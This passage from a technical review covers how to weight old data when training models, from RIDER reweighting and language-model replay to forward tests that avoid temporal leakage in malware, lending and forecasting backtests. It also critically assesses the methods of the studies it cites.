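Jeong and colleagues tested the combined version on the yearbook portraits that Holzinger and Colletti used to measure decay. The task was again to classify portraits as male or female, using portraits from before 1970 for training and later ones for testing. They took models that other researchers had trained by 11 methods, kept their learned features, and trained a small new network on those features with RIDER's weights. Accuracy rose for ten of the 11 methods, by 2.8 points on average, and fell by 0.2 points for the other. The largest gain was 5.6 points. With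 ordinary training, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.0%.

Some of the gain may not come from the weights. The paper compares the original models with versions that add the extra network, but its published table includes no version in which the same network learned from equally weighted portraits. Each figure also averages only three training runs, which in some cases differed from one another by more than the gain.

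The test on financial markets used the second version. The task was to predict the next day's volatility (how much prices move) for 15 stock indices between 2006 and 2012, a period that includes the financial crisis. The researchers refitted the model every week. RIDER had significantly lower error than both pooling and a window of the last ten weeks (p < 0.001 for each), but did not differ significantly from exponential discounting (p = 0.57). The researchers fixed the ten-week window in advance but tuned the settings of the other methods, so the test provides little evidence about how a well-chosen window would have done.

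On average, RIDER's weights for the S&P 500 index looked much like exponential ones. Jeong and colleagues suggest that their theory may therefore explain why exponential discounting works so well in finance. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they required that the weights never increase with age and capped the newest week's weight at a level taken from exponential discounting. Both restrictions push the result towards an exponential curve.

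### When older data is the better guide

Windows and exponential discounting never give an older record more weight than a newer one, but in seasonal data the older record can be more relevant. For a shop planning its Christmas stock, last December is a better guide than last month.

Jeong and colleagues' third test shows that even the most recent December may not provide the best training data. They predicted how long taxi rides in Manhattan and Brooklyn would take in the second half of December 2022, using trips from December 2019, 2020 and 2021. They set the weights by comparing travel speeds in November 2022 with those in the three earlier Novembers, by time of day and pick-up area. This information would have been available before the rides took place. Trips from 2020 got a weight of zero most of the time, and those from 2019 got slightly more weight than those from 2021, probably because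 the pandemic had changed traffic drastically in 2020 and still affected it in 2021.

These weights gave significantly lower error than pooling the three years or using only 2021. They also did better than a version that compared trip distances, which are an input, but not speeds, which depend on the outcome. As with importance weighting, comparing inputs alone missed part of the change. The p-values were below 0.00001, but they come from 100 random samples of the same months, so they show only that the result does not depend on which trips were drawn. The method may not work as well in another year, because a year after a pandemic is an unusually favourable case.

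Rare events are another reason to keep old data. If a banking crisis happens about once every ten years, an effective sample of 199 days contains on average one-twentieth of a crisis. A discount factor of 0.99 a day reduces the weight of a ten-year-old crisis to roughly one part in ten thousand trillion. The model would give a crisis a probability near zero, although the old records are the only evidence of how one unfolds. In RIDER's terms, sampling error dominates for such events, which favours pooling. The same developer may therefore want to discount old data much more slowly when modelling crises than when modelling ordinary days.

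What has changed about the old records also matters. Zahn and colleagues tested this by adding artificial drift to a small dataset of 178 wines, which the model had to sort into three classes. They divided the data into five periods and discounted older data mildly, so that the oldest period kept about two-thirds of the newest one's weight. In one experiment, older records were more likely to have out-of-date labels. In the other, the labels stayed correct but the measurements of older wines had shifted.

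With shifted measurements, discounting never helped, and it raised the error by between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. With outdated labels, their main method gave these error rates:

| Rate of label drift | Without discounting | With discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.4 | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Zahn and colleagues conclude that discounting helps when labels have aged. Their reasoning is sound, since a model learns a wrong rule from wrong labels, but it can still learn a right one from shifted measurements if the labels are correct. However, their table gives this conclusion little support. Discounting helped at only one of the five rates and did slightly worse at the other four, so the gain may be chance. A second variant of their method improved by a similar amount at the same rate, from 15.0% to 13.3%. The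 effect of age is also harder to isolate because 30% of the records were deliberately corrupted.

### Replaying old text to language models

For a large language model, how much weight to give old data depends partly on compute. Retraining from scratch on all text whenever new text appears takes a great deal of compute. Continuing to train the existing model on new text alone takes much less, but Lazaridou and colleagues found that it makes the model worse on older text. A common compromise is *replay*, in which each update mixes new text with some of the old.

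In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, the public web archive, from May 2013 to July 2024. They tried to keep later information out of the earlier months. For example, they left out a standard text-quality filter because its developers had trained it on text from the whole period. Their main models had three billion parameters. They first trained each model on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from May 2013, then updated it once for each of the 113 later releases.

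They tried two replay ratios. In the first, every month seen so far gets an equal share of the update, so by the end the newest month makes up less than 1% of it. In the second, the newest month always gets half and the earlier months share the rest equally. The first is close to RIDER's pooling scheme, and the second is close to its scheme that gives the newest period a large weight and the others a small equal weight. The match is not exact because a language model also retains some of what it learned in earlier updates.

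For comparison, Li and colleagues trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, and used the latest available one for each date. The table gives perplexity on general web text, relative to a model trained from scratch on all 114 months of data. The continually updated models saw 440 billion tokens in total.

| Training | Text from earlier months | Text from the newest month | Text from later months |
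|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new, half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Half new, half replay, with smaller training steps over time | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Equal shares for all months | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Retraining every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Replay with gradually smaller training steps did almost as well on old text as periodic retraining, and better on new and later text. It also used 2.6 times less computation, because the seven separately retrained models needed 1.16 trillion tokens in total. An organisation that would otherwise retrain every two years would benefit from this saving, but updating did worse than retraining when both used the same number of tokens. The last of the seven models saw only 220 billion tokens. When Li and colleagues gave the continually updated model the same 220 billion, its perplexity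 on older text was 2.5% higher than the final retrained model's, and periodic retraining also did better on new text.

The table also shows that replay did not improve the models' performance on general text from the future. Training only on new text gave the lowest perplexity on both the newest month and later ones. Replay helped with text from the past. Whether that is useful depends on what people use the model for, since a user may well ask about something written ten years ago that is still true.

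The difference is clearer in results for particular subjects. Li and colleagues measured perplexity on answers from a mathematics question-and-answer site and from StackOverflow, a similar site for programmers, and on documentation for the programming libraries NumPy and PyTorch. The figures below are for text from around the time of each update, again relative to the final retrained model.

| Subject | New text only | Half replay | Equal shares |
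|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |
| NumPy | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| StackOverflow | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% |
| PyTorch | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% |

Replaying old text helped with mathematics, where the most useful web text came from before February 2016. It also helped with NumPy, which dates from 1995. Models trained only on new text improved at NumPy until about 2016 and then lost that knowledge, because the library features most prominently in the earlier crawls. StackOverflow changes faster, and models did better on it the less old text they saw. PyTorch came out in 2016, so when models replayed crawls from 2013 to 2015, part of every update went to text written before the library existed.

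No single replay ratio suits all four subjects. Equal shares gave the best result in the table for mathematics and by far the worst for PyTorch. Li and colleagues propose adapting the ratio to the material as a next step. Such a method would need more than the date of old text to determine whether it is still useful.

A model can sometimes do without replay because the new text repeats the old. On Wikipedia passages that had not changed between versions, models trained only on new text stayed competitive with those that used replay. Performance on a given month's Wikipedia often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl. One explanation is that later crawls still contained the same facts, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that new releases of Common Crawl include many old pages.

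### Labelling text with its date

Discounting and replay both determine how much old text a model is trained on. A developer can also keep all of it and put a date on each document. Suppose one article names Barack Obama as the US president and another names Donald Trump. Without dates, the two articles conflict, and the model may answer with whichever name appears more often. If each article begins with its year, the model can learn both facts, and a user who wants the current answer can supply the current date.

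Labelling each record with its date makes the date one of the model's inputs. The model can then learn how the relation between X and y changes over time, with the old records as evidence of that change. This could, in principle, avoid the choice between mathematics and PyTorch, because the model would not have to treat text from 2014 as a description of 2024. Li and colleagues list date labels among the promising directions for later work and cite two approaches from 2022, by Rosin and colleagues and by Dhingra and colleagues. The TiC-LM experiments did not use labels, so they offer no evidence on how much labels would improve a model trained on web crawls.

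Date labels on web text would also often be wrong, because crawls include many old pages and a label based on the crawl date would mark some old facts as current. A developer would need the date the text was written, which many web pages do not give.

Even correct date labels stop at the training cutoff. If a user in 2026 gives the present date to a model with a 2024 cutoff, the model was never trained on documents with that label. It may continue a regular trend, such as a rising population, but its training data can't include the winner of an election held after the cutoff.

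## Leakage in ordinary prediction models, and tests that respect time

Every scheme for weighting old data has settings, such as window length or a discount factor, which developers choose by testing models on later data. If the models have access to information from after the as-of date, the test will favour whichever one makes the most use of it, and developers may choose the wrong settings.

To prevent this, testers can apply the same availability rule as in the recession example. A value v with availability date a(v) may enter a prediction with as-of date t only if

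a(v) ≤ t

The rule applies to the inputs of the case being predicted, and also to every label in the training data, the choice of settings, and the decision about which cases belong in the sample. A value calculated from other values is available only once all of them are. If a system makes several predictions a day, the tester needs times as well as dates, because a figure released at noon was not available for a prediction made at nine.

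### Random splits of dated records

The standard test in machine learning is *k-fold cross-validation*. With ten folds, the tester divides the records at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. If the records have dates, most test cases are older than some of the training data.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured what this does to programs that detect malicious Android apps. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and re-tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

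F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Testing on past apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts at least one member of almost every family into the training data, so the detector only has to recognise programs similar to those it was trained on. In real use, it also faces new families that appeared after its training data was collected.

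Leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.91 to 0.58. In cross-validation, the detector was trained on nine-tenths of the apps from a three-year period, whereas in the forward test it was trained on one year of apps and then run for two years without an update. The lower figure applies to that second setup, and regular retraining might raise it.

The forward test also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three detectors in the original papers. In cross-validation on the new dataset, DREBIN was level with the third detector, which uses deep learning. In the forward test, the deep-learning detector did best over the two years, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months.

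Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test. All training apps must be older than all test apps. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, because otherwise the detector can learn to tell the periods apart, for instance by the version of Android that an app was written for. The share of malware in the test must match the share in the real world. This last condition has nothing to do with dates, but ignoring it can hide the whole effect of time. When MaMaDroid was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later apps, 90% of which were malware, it could score 0.96, barely better than the 0.95 it would get by flagging every app.

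Their test still breaks the availability rule in one respect, because it orders the apps by date but not the labels. The labels came from antivirus programs, and the paper notes that these programs' verdicts take about a year to settle. Someone training a detector on 1 January 2015 would not have had the final verdicts on apps from late 2014.

Later work on Android malware has confirmed the direction of the result but not its size. *AndroTruth* (2025) found that two programs for sorting malware into families did much worse when trained on earlier years and tested on later ones than in random five-fold tests. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) also found a clear decline over time in what they believe is the largest benchmark of its kind. But *LAMDA* (2025) compared four detectors on its own collection and on an older one, API Graph, where their scores changed only modestly from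 year to year. How much a random split overstates a detector's performance therefore depends heavily on how the apps were collected.

### How common leakage is

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews from across the sciences and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on their website had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Their 2022 preprint gives an earlier count by field. Reviewers had found pitfalls in all 62 papers they examined in one area of radiology, in 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and in 23 of 41 in genomics.

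These figures show that peer review often lets leakage through, but they do not measure how common leakage is in science as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found errors, and the counts by field can include papers with other faults. Only some of their eight types of leakage involve time.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can affect results. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression in any of these papers. They add that the errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

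An earlier version of that study, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, reports that one of the four papers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and that two others had misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. Suppose a country's income for 1995 is missing and a program estimates it from all the other records, including those for 2005. The estimate is in the 1995 row, but its availability date is 2005 or later.

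### Late inputs, missing failures and tuned settings

Splitting records by date does not remove information that was added to a record after its date. This problem is common in hospital data. For example, a diagnosis code may be stored under the day of admission even though a clerk entered it after the patient went home. A model that predicts the diagnosis from the admission record would then do very well whether the test split is random or by date, but fail on the ward, where the code has not yet been entered.

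A subtler version affects alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients develop sepsis, and an alert goes off for 80 of them before they meet the formal definition. The tester reports that the alert caught 80%. But in 50 of those 80 cases, a doctor had already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, and the order was one of the alert's inputs. The staff could have learned something new from only the other 30 alerts.

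The availability rule alone does not catch this mistake, because the order was already on record when the alert went off. The tester chose the wrong as-of date. An alert is useful only if it comes before the staff act, so the test should score only what the system predicted before treatment began.

The choice of sample can also leak information about the future. Suppose a tester wants to know how a stock-picking model would have done from 2015 to 2025 and starts from a list of the 400 companies in some market today. In 2015 there were 500, and 100 of them have since gone bankrupt and left their shareholders with nothing. If the surviving companies gained 50% on average, the average gain for all 500 was 20%. A model that picks at random from today's list will therefore appear to beat the market by 30 percentage points on average. No one knew in 2015 which companies would survive, so the tester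 has to start from the 2015 list.

Information from the test period leaks into a model when the tester chooses its settings by their results on that period. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, with a true score of 0.65, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.01. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.67 on average. Nobody could have known at the start of the period which version would score highest, so in a fair test the tester chooses the version using earlier data.

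### Storing data as it stood

Point-in-time storage makes the availability rule easy to apply. Instead of overwriting a figure when a correction arrives, the database adds a row. With invented figures for a company that, like Enron, later restated its earnings, it would look like this:

| Profit for the year | Value | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 100 million | 15 February 2000 |
| 2000 | 120 million | 14 February 2001 |
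| 1999 | 40 million | 10 April 2002 |
| 2000 | 30 million | 10 April 2002 |

For each year, the tester takes the latest row whose availability date is on or before the as-of date. On 1 March 2001 the company seems to have made 100 million and then 120 million, a rise of 20%. An ordinary database would hold only the last two rows, which show a fall of 25%. A model tested on those rows could appear to predict the company's collapse by using a decline that investors had no way of seeing.

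The date attached to a record is often not the date the record became available. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in Android research, where many datasets use the date stored inside the app's program file. Attackers can easily change that date, and newer Android development tools remove it by default. Even a correct date shows only when the app was built, and old malware often reappears years later, so the paper recommends using the date the app appeared in the store.

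They also showed that a sample of apps from past years can depend on when it is drawn. They took a collection of apps from 2014 to 2018 that other researchers had sampled in 2019, and drew new samples for the same years from the same archive, both as it stood in May 2025 and as it had stood in 2019. They could reconstruct the 2019 version because the archive records when it acquired each app. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in the 2014 training data. Those test years would probably be easier for a detector, even though the apps are supposed to date from the same years.

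### Moving the test forward

With the data stored in this way, a forward test goes as follows.

1. Choose an as-of date t, and work out how long labels take to arrive. Call this delay d.
2. Train on cases from before t − d, using each case's inputs as they stood when a prediction on it would have been due.
3. Choose all settings within that training data, by training on its earlier part and checking on its later part, with the same gap between them.
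4. Freeze the model and predict the cases that arrive between t and the next as-of date. Save the predictions.
5. Score the saved predictions when their labels have arrived.
6. Move t forward and repeat. Report the score for each period as well as the average.

The tester cannot carry out step 2 for a language model that another company trained, and what the model retains from its training text then becomes a separate problem.

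Step 2 leaves a gap between the last training case and the first test case. Consider a lender who counts a loan as a default if the borrower stops paying within twelve months. The outcome is known a year after the loan, so d is one year. With a training window of three years, the calendar is:

| As-of date | Train on loans from | Leave out loans from | Predict loans from | Last outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
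| 1 January 2021 | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 31 December 2022 |
| 1 January 2022 | 2018–2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 31 December 2023 |
| 1 January 2023 | 2019–2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 31 December 2024 |

Using loans from 2020 before their twelve months are up can distort the training data, even if some outcomes are already clear. Suppose the lender made 1,000 loans on 1 July 2020 and 100 of them will default, evenly spread over the next twelve months. By 1 January 2021, about 50 have defaulted, and no loan has yet completed its twelve months. If the lender trains only on the loans whose outcome is known, every one of them is a default. If it counts the open loans as repaid, the default rate is 5% instead of 10%. The lender can avoid both errors by leaving out the whole group or by using statistical methods designed for unfinished cases.

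The gap means the model trains on older data. When it predicts a loan in December 2021, its newest training example is two years old. Retraining every month instead of every year would cut that to about thirteen months, but the lender would still have to wait a year for outcomes.

### A test on 1.3 million loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, ran a forward test of this kind, but without the gap. Their data covers 1,347,681 loans from June 2007 to December 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. The model used ten facts about each loan, such as its amount and purpose and the borrower's income and credit score. The first training period ended on 31 December 2009, and each year from 2010 to 2018 was a test window.

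They compared four policies:

- **Static.** Train once on the loans from before 2010 and never update.
- **Recalibration.** Keep the model, but adjust its probabilities every year to match the previous year's defaults.
- **Rolling retraining.** Train a new model every year on the three preceding years.
- **Triggered updates.** Retrain or recalibrate only when the new loans differ enough from recent ones.

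Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also gave each policy a penalty of five units for each retraining and one for each recalibration, and measured volatility, how much the AUC and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities change from one year to the next.

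| Policy | Average AUC | Average Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.608 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibration | 0.608 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Rolling retraining | 0.661 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Recalibration leaves the AUC unchanged because it adjusts the predicted probabilities but hardly changes the ranking of borrowers. Rolling retraining raises the AUC by 0.053. Part of that gain may come from having more data, if the later three-year windows contain more loans than the original training data. The study does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of newer data.

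The test breaks the availability rule in two places. Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge that they treat each year's outcomes as fully known at evaluation time, although defaults become known months later. Their model for 2015 trains on loans from 2012 to 2014. If an outcome takes twelve months to become known, a lender on 1 January 2015 would have known the results only for loans made by the end of 2013. If the test had allowed for this delay, every retrained model would have used data a year older, and the gain of 0.053 might have been smaller.

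The other breach affects the triggered policy, which the paper recommends and which needs thresholds for how much change should set off an update. According to the detailed description, Rahman and Tabassum built 69 pairs of thresholds from the changes they observed between 2010 and 2018, although they write elsewhere that the thresholds come from loans issued before 2010. The 69 pairs led to 23 different sequences of updates. They then chose the least volatile policy with a cost of at most 15, judged on the same nine years that they used for the comparison. The low volatility of 0.029 therefore results partly from this selection. A neighbouring choice with one fewer recalibration had a volatility of 0.035, worse than never updating. It would have been fairer to choose the thresholds on 2010 to 2013 and test them on the remaining years.

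The evidence for retraining is stronger than the evidence for the triggers because, as far as the paper shows, nobody tuned the three-year window on the results.

### What late labels do to a running score

A lender who uses a model every day also wants to know how well it is doing now. The usual method scores each prediction and then immediately trains on the case, which assumes that the label is already available. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes a version for late labels. The system saves its prediction when a case arrives, puts the case in a queue, and trains on it only when the label comes in. The score always uses the saved prediction, because the model may have learned from other cases while waiting for the label.

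Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated how delayed labels affect the running score. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the score mostly just lags. When labels took about 25 steps to arrive and the score covered roughly the last 100 steps, the average error in recall was under 0.01.

The problem is worse when one outcome takes longer to confirm than the other. If 40 of the 100 payments a bank flags are fraudulent, and customers confirm the 60 honest ones within days while fraud takes two months to establish, the detector's measured precision is at first 0% instead of 40%.

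Prati and de Faria report a case in which positives took 60 steps to confirm and negatives took 5, and measured recall was 0.859 when the true value was 0.711. Chance and the age of the confirmed positives are a more likely explanation for the gap than the one they give, the excess of quickly confirmed negatives. Recall depends only on the positives, so that excess cannot change it. The result comes from a single run, and across 200 runs of a related simulation with the same average delays, the error in recall averaged only −0.003.

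The largest errors came from labels that never arrive. A bank does not find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose 100 applicants would default, and the model rejects 70 of them and approves 30. Its true recall is 70%. If the bank checks one in ten rejections by granting the loan anyway, it sees 7 of the 70 rejected defaulters and all 30 approved ones, so measured recall is 7/37, or 19%. In the simulations with a 10% check, measured recall was about 0.43 too low.

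If the bank knows how often it checks, it can count each checked rejection ten times, which restores the 70 and the correct recall. In the simulations, this left an average error of only −0.03, but the results varied a lot between runs because a few cases carried so much weight. Prati and de Faria propose filling in each missing label with the model's own probability, adjusted to match past outcomes, and replacing it with the real label if that arrives. This reduced the error to +0.01, with much less variation. On real card payments with simulated checks and delays, the recall estimate was still 0.14 too low. When all labels arrived but positive ones took longer, the correction made the estimate worse, with an error of +0.055 instead of −0.003.

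### When a random split is good enough

Forward tests use data less efficiently than cross-validation. In the lender's calendar, loans from before 2021 are never used for testing, and each model trains on only three years of data. Ten-fold cross-validation would use every loan for testing and train each model on 90% of them, so its scores would be less noisy. With a few hundred records, the scores from a forward test may be too noisy to distinguish a good model from a poor one.

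If the data is stationary and the records are independent, cross-validation is valid and makes better use of the data. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend it for estimating how a detector would perform without drift. A random split does little harm when testing a program that reads handwritten digits, for instance, provided that no writer appears in both the training and the test data. The inputs still have to pass the availability rule, because a random split doesn't remove a diagnosis code that someone entered too late.

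When there is drift, cross-validation's extra precision is of little use, because the method estimates how the model would do on more data from the same mix of years. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that random and forward splits measure different things, and that people who deploy a system need only one of them. Running both can still be informative. If the scores are close, time probably matters little for the task, and the tester can rely more on the less noisy score.

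Forward tests are noisy, and Chow and colleagues show how misleading that noise can be. They trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, four times in a row. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over each test year.

| Train, then test | DREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
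| Average | 0.72 | 0.56 |

A tester with only the last split would have chosen MalScan, which was far behind in the other three. Chow and colleagues call this *temporal luck* and recommend reporting the average and spread of results across all the splits. The 2024 extension of *TESSERACT* found that even retrained detectors may perform unevenly over time.

Averaging over splits makes the result depend less on the choice of split, but all the splits come from the same stretch of history. Rahman and Tabassum tried to estimate the uncertainty in their loan results by randomly drawing nine years, with repeats, from the nine they had, 1,000 times. For the static policy, this gave a 95% range for volatility of 0.033 to 0.078, which excludes the measured value of 0.032, probably because volatility depends on the order of the years and the random draws scramble it. They describe the exercise as exploratory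 and suggest that several independent histories would give firmer evidence.

The United States had no recession between 2010 and 2018, so the loan test contains no evidence about how any of the four policies would perform in one, and rearranging the data from those nine years cannot supply it. A lender who wants that evidence needs data from another period or country that had a recession.

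## Telling recall from skill in a language model's backtest

A lender can retrain its model for each as-of date, but someone testing a commercial language model on the recession question must use it as its developer trained it, on text up to June 2025.

### How the outcome gets into the model

Text written after the as-of date can reveal the answer to the recession question without containing the question itself, because the same events determined both the answer and what the news reported.

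Zhang and Stadie distinguish *answer leakage*, where the model has memorised the outcome, from *evidence leakage*, where it has learned from later text that bears on the outcome. For example, a model trained on the sentence "the economy shrank for two quarters in 2024" may give a recession a probability of 0.99. If the only later text in its training data is about redundancies in the autumn of 2024, it may give 0.6, when a forecast without leakage would have been 0.3. Evidence leakage is harder to notice because 0.6 looks like an ordinary forecast.

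### The before-and-after check

The usual way to look for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from programming contests, gives the date of each contest, which makes the comparison easy. Its developers reported that several models did clearly worse on problems published after their cutoffs. Testers commonly read such a drop as a sign of leakage, and the absence of a drop as a sign that the scores are clean. That reading depends on three premises:

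1. The training text can contain the outcomes of questions that resolved before the cutoff, but not of later ones.
2. A model that has read the relevant material scores better because of it.
3. Without leakage, the model would score equally well on both sides of the cutoff.

Premise 1 is safe if the model cannot search the web, nobody has trained it further, and its stated cutoff is correct, though stated cutoffs are often in doubt. The other two premises have both been challenged.

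Premise 3 doesn't account for the *recency effect*, a model's legitimate advantage on events close to its training cutoff. Training data that ends in June 2025 gives a model a roughly accurate picture of prices, governments and wars in August 2025. By June 2026 that information is a year old, so the model's forecasts are likely to be worse, even if no leakage helped the earlier ones.

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their stated cutoffs, so that no answer could have been in the training text. The questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which also supplied the crowd's forecast for each one. The score was the model's improvement on the crowd,

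s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

where c is the crowd's forecast, P the model's, and Y the outcome (1 or 0). If the crowd gave a recession 0.2, the model gave it 0.3 and it happened, s would be 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15.

Zhang and Stadie split each model's questions at the median date and compared the halves. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by between 0.044 and 0.061, so a tester using the before-and-after check would have flagged all four for leakage that could not have happened. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and its questions covered just five months. When they restricted all five models to those months, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap therefore depended mainly on the length of the test period.

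Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, but their data does not rule out a change in the questions, which would also make the check fail. If the crowd was harder to beat on the later questions, every model would show a similar gap.

### When exposure leaves no trace

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), a separate group, challenge premise 2 in *Test of Time*. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. Developers commonly train on such papers, so by the usual reasoning models should do better on questions from papers published before their cutoffs. Eight models showed no such pattern, and on average they scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs.

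The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked models to fill them in. On 400 papers, three models did worse on those from after their cutoffs, by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points. The paper reports no significance test for these small drops. On an earlier collection of mathematics papers, three other models scored between 3.5 and 5.3 points lower.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewriting changes the material enough that a model no longer connects the question with what it has read. They also had a language model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, and the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. Results were more mixed for questions about news events on Wikipedia. Rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop only from 7.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 2.7 to 0.6. GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8.

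For most of these models, outsiders cannot check whether the training data contained the papers. The researchers therefore took 40 papers known to be in the public training data of OLMo-2, an open model. For each question, they ranked 10,000 training documents by their estimated influence on the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones.

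This is good evidence that a model can have read the source of a question with no sign of it in its scores, though 40 papers is a small sample. It does not show that leakage inflated the scores on the rewritten questions. If the model couldn't use what it had read, those scores were not inflated, and the lack of a drop was misleading only about exposure. For someone who wants to know how well a model forecasts, whether the score is inflated matters more than whether the model was exposed to the source.

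Leakage can inflate a model's score on questions from before the cutoff even if the score stays level afterward. Scores in Zhang and colleagues' study rose after the cutoffs, and they suggest this may be because more of the recent papers contain trivial results. Easier questions after the cutoff could offset the drop that leakage would otherwise cause.

### Why more questions do not help

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of forecasts and outcomes alone can separate leakage from recency. For a question of difficulty x that resolves at time g, counted from the cutoff and negative before it, they write the average Brier score as

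m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

The tester can measure m. The honest error m₀ is the Brier score the model would get from legitimate knowledge alone, and L is the reduction due to leakage. They assume only that L is never negative and that it is zero after the cutoff. Because of recency and other changes, m₀ may vary over time in any way. The quantity the tester wants is the average inflation before the cutoff,

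B = E[m₀ − m | g < 0]

The theorem states that the data restricts B only to the range

0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m | g < 0]

and that every value in the range fits the data equally well.

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on a million questions from before its cutoff and 0.17 on a million from after it. Its error without leakage (m₀) may be 0.17 in both periods, with leakage (L) lowering the earlier score by 0.05. Or the model may know the earlier period better, so that m₀ there is 0.12 and nothing has leaked. Both explanations predict the same forecasts and outcomes, so another million questions would give a more precise estimate of the 0.12 but would not separate m₀ from L. Likewise, if a model scores 0.15 in both periods, m₀ before the cutoff may be 0.15, or it may be 0.20 because the questions were harder, with leakage lowering the score by 0.05.

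In the first case, B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. The top of that range is absurd because it requires an honest error of 1, which means complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. A tester who assumes the model would do no worse than answering 0.5 to everything can cap the honest error at 0.25, which narrows the range to 0 to 0.13. That range still covers everything from a clean backtest to a model with no forecasting skill.

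Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu had made a related argument in *The Memorization Problem* (2025). As Zhang and Stadie summarise it, once a model has trained on the outcomes, nobody can establish how well it would have forecast them without that training. Zhang and Stadie add the recency effect as a separate cause of good scores. They also argue that a tester can work out how well the model would have forecast without the training by using one piece of information from outside the backtest.

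### What a partial memory is worth

The theorem leaves the size of L open. To estimate where it is large, Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast h to the outcome Y:

P = (1 − w)h + wY

The remaining error is P − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y). If b = (h − Y)² is the honest Brier score, the score with leakage is (1 − w)²b, and the gain is

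b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

Take an honest forecast of 0.3 for a recession that then happens, so that b is 0.49.

| Fraction w | Forecast | Brier score | Gain | Share of the gain from full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.4900 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 0.0931 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 0.2499 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.3675 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.4900 | 100% |

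If partial recall moves a model's forecast halfway to the actual outcome, its Brier score improves by three-quarters as much as it would with full recall. The Brier score squares the error, so the first steps towards the outcome improve the score most. On a pass-or-fail task, such as a programming problem, half the recall brings only half the gain.

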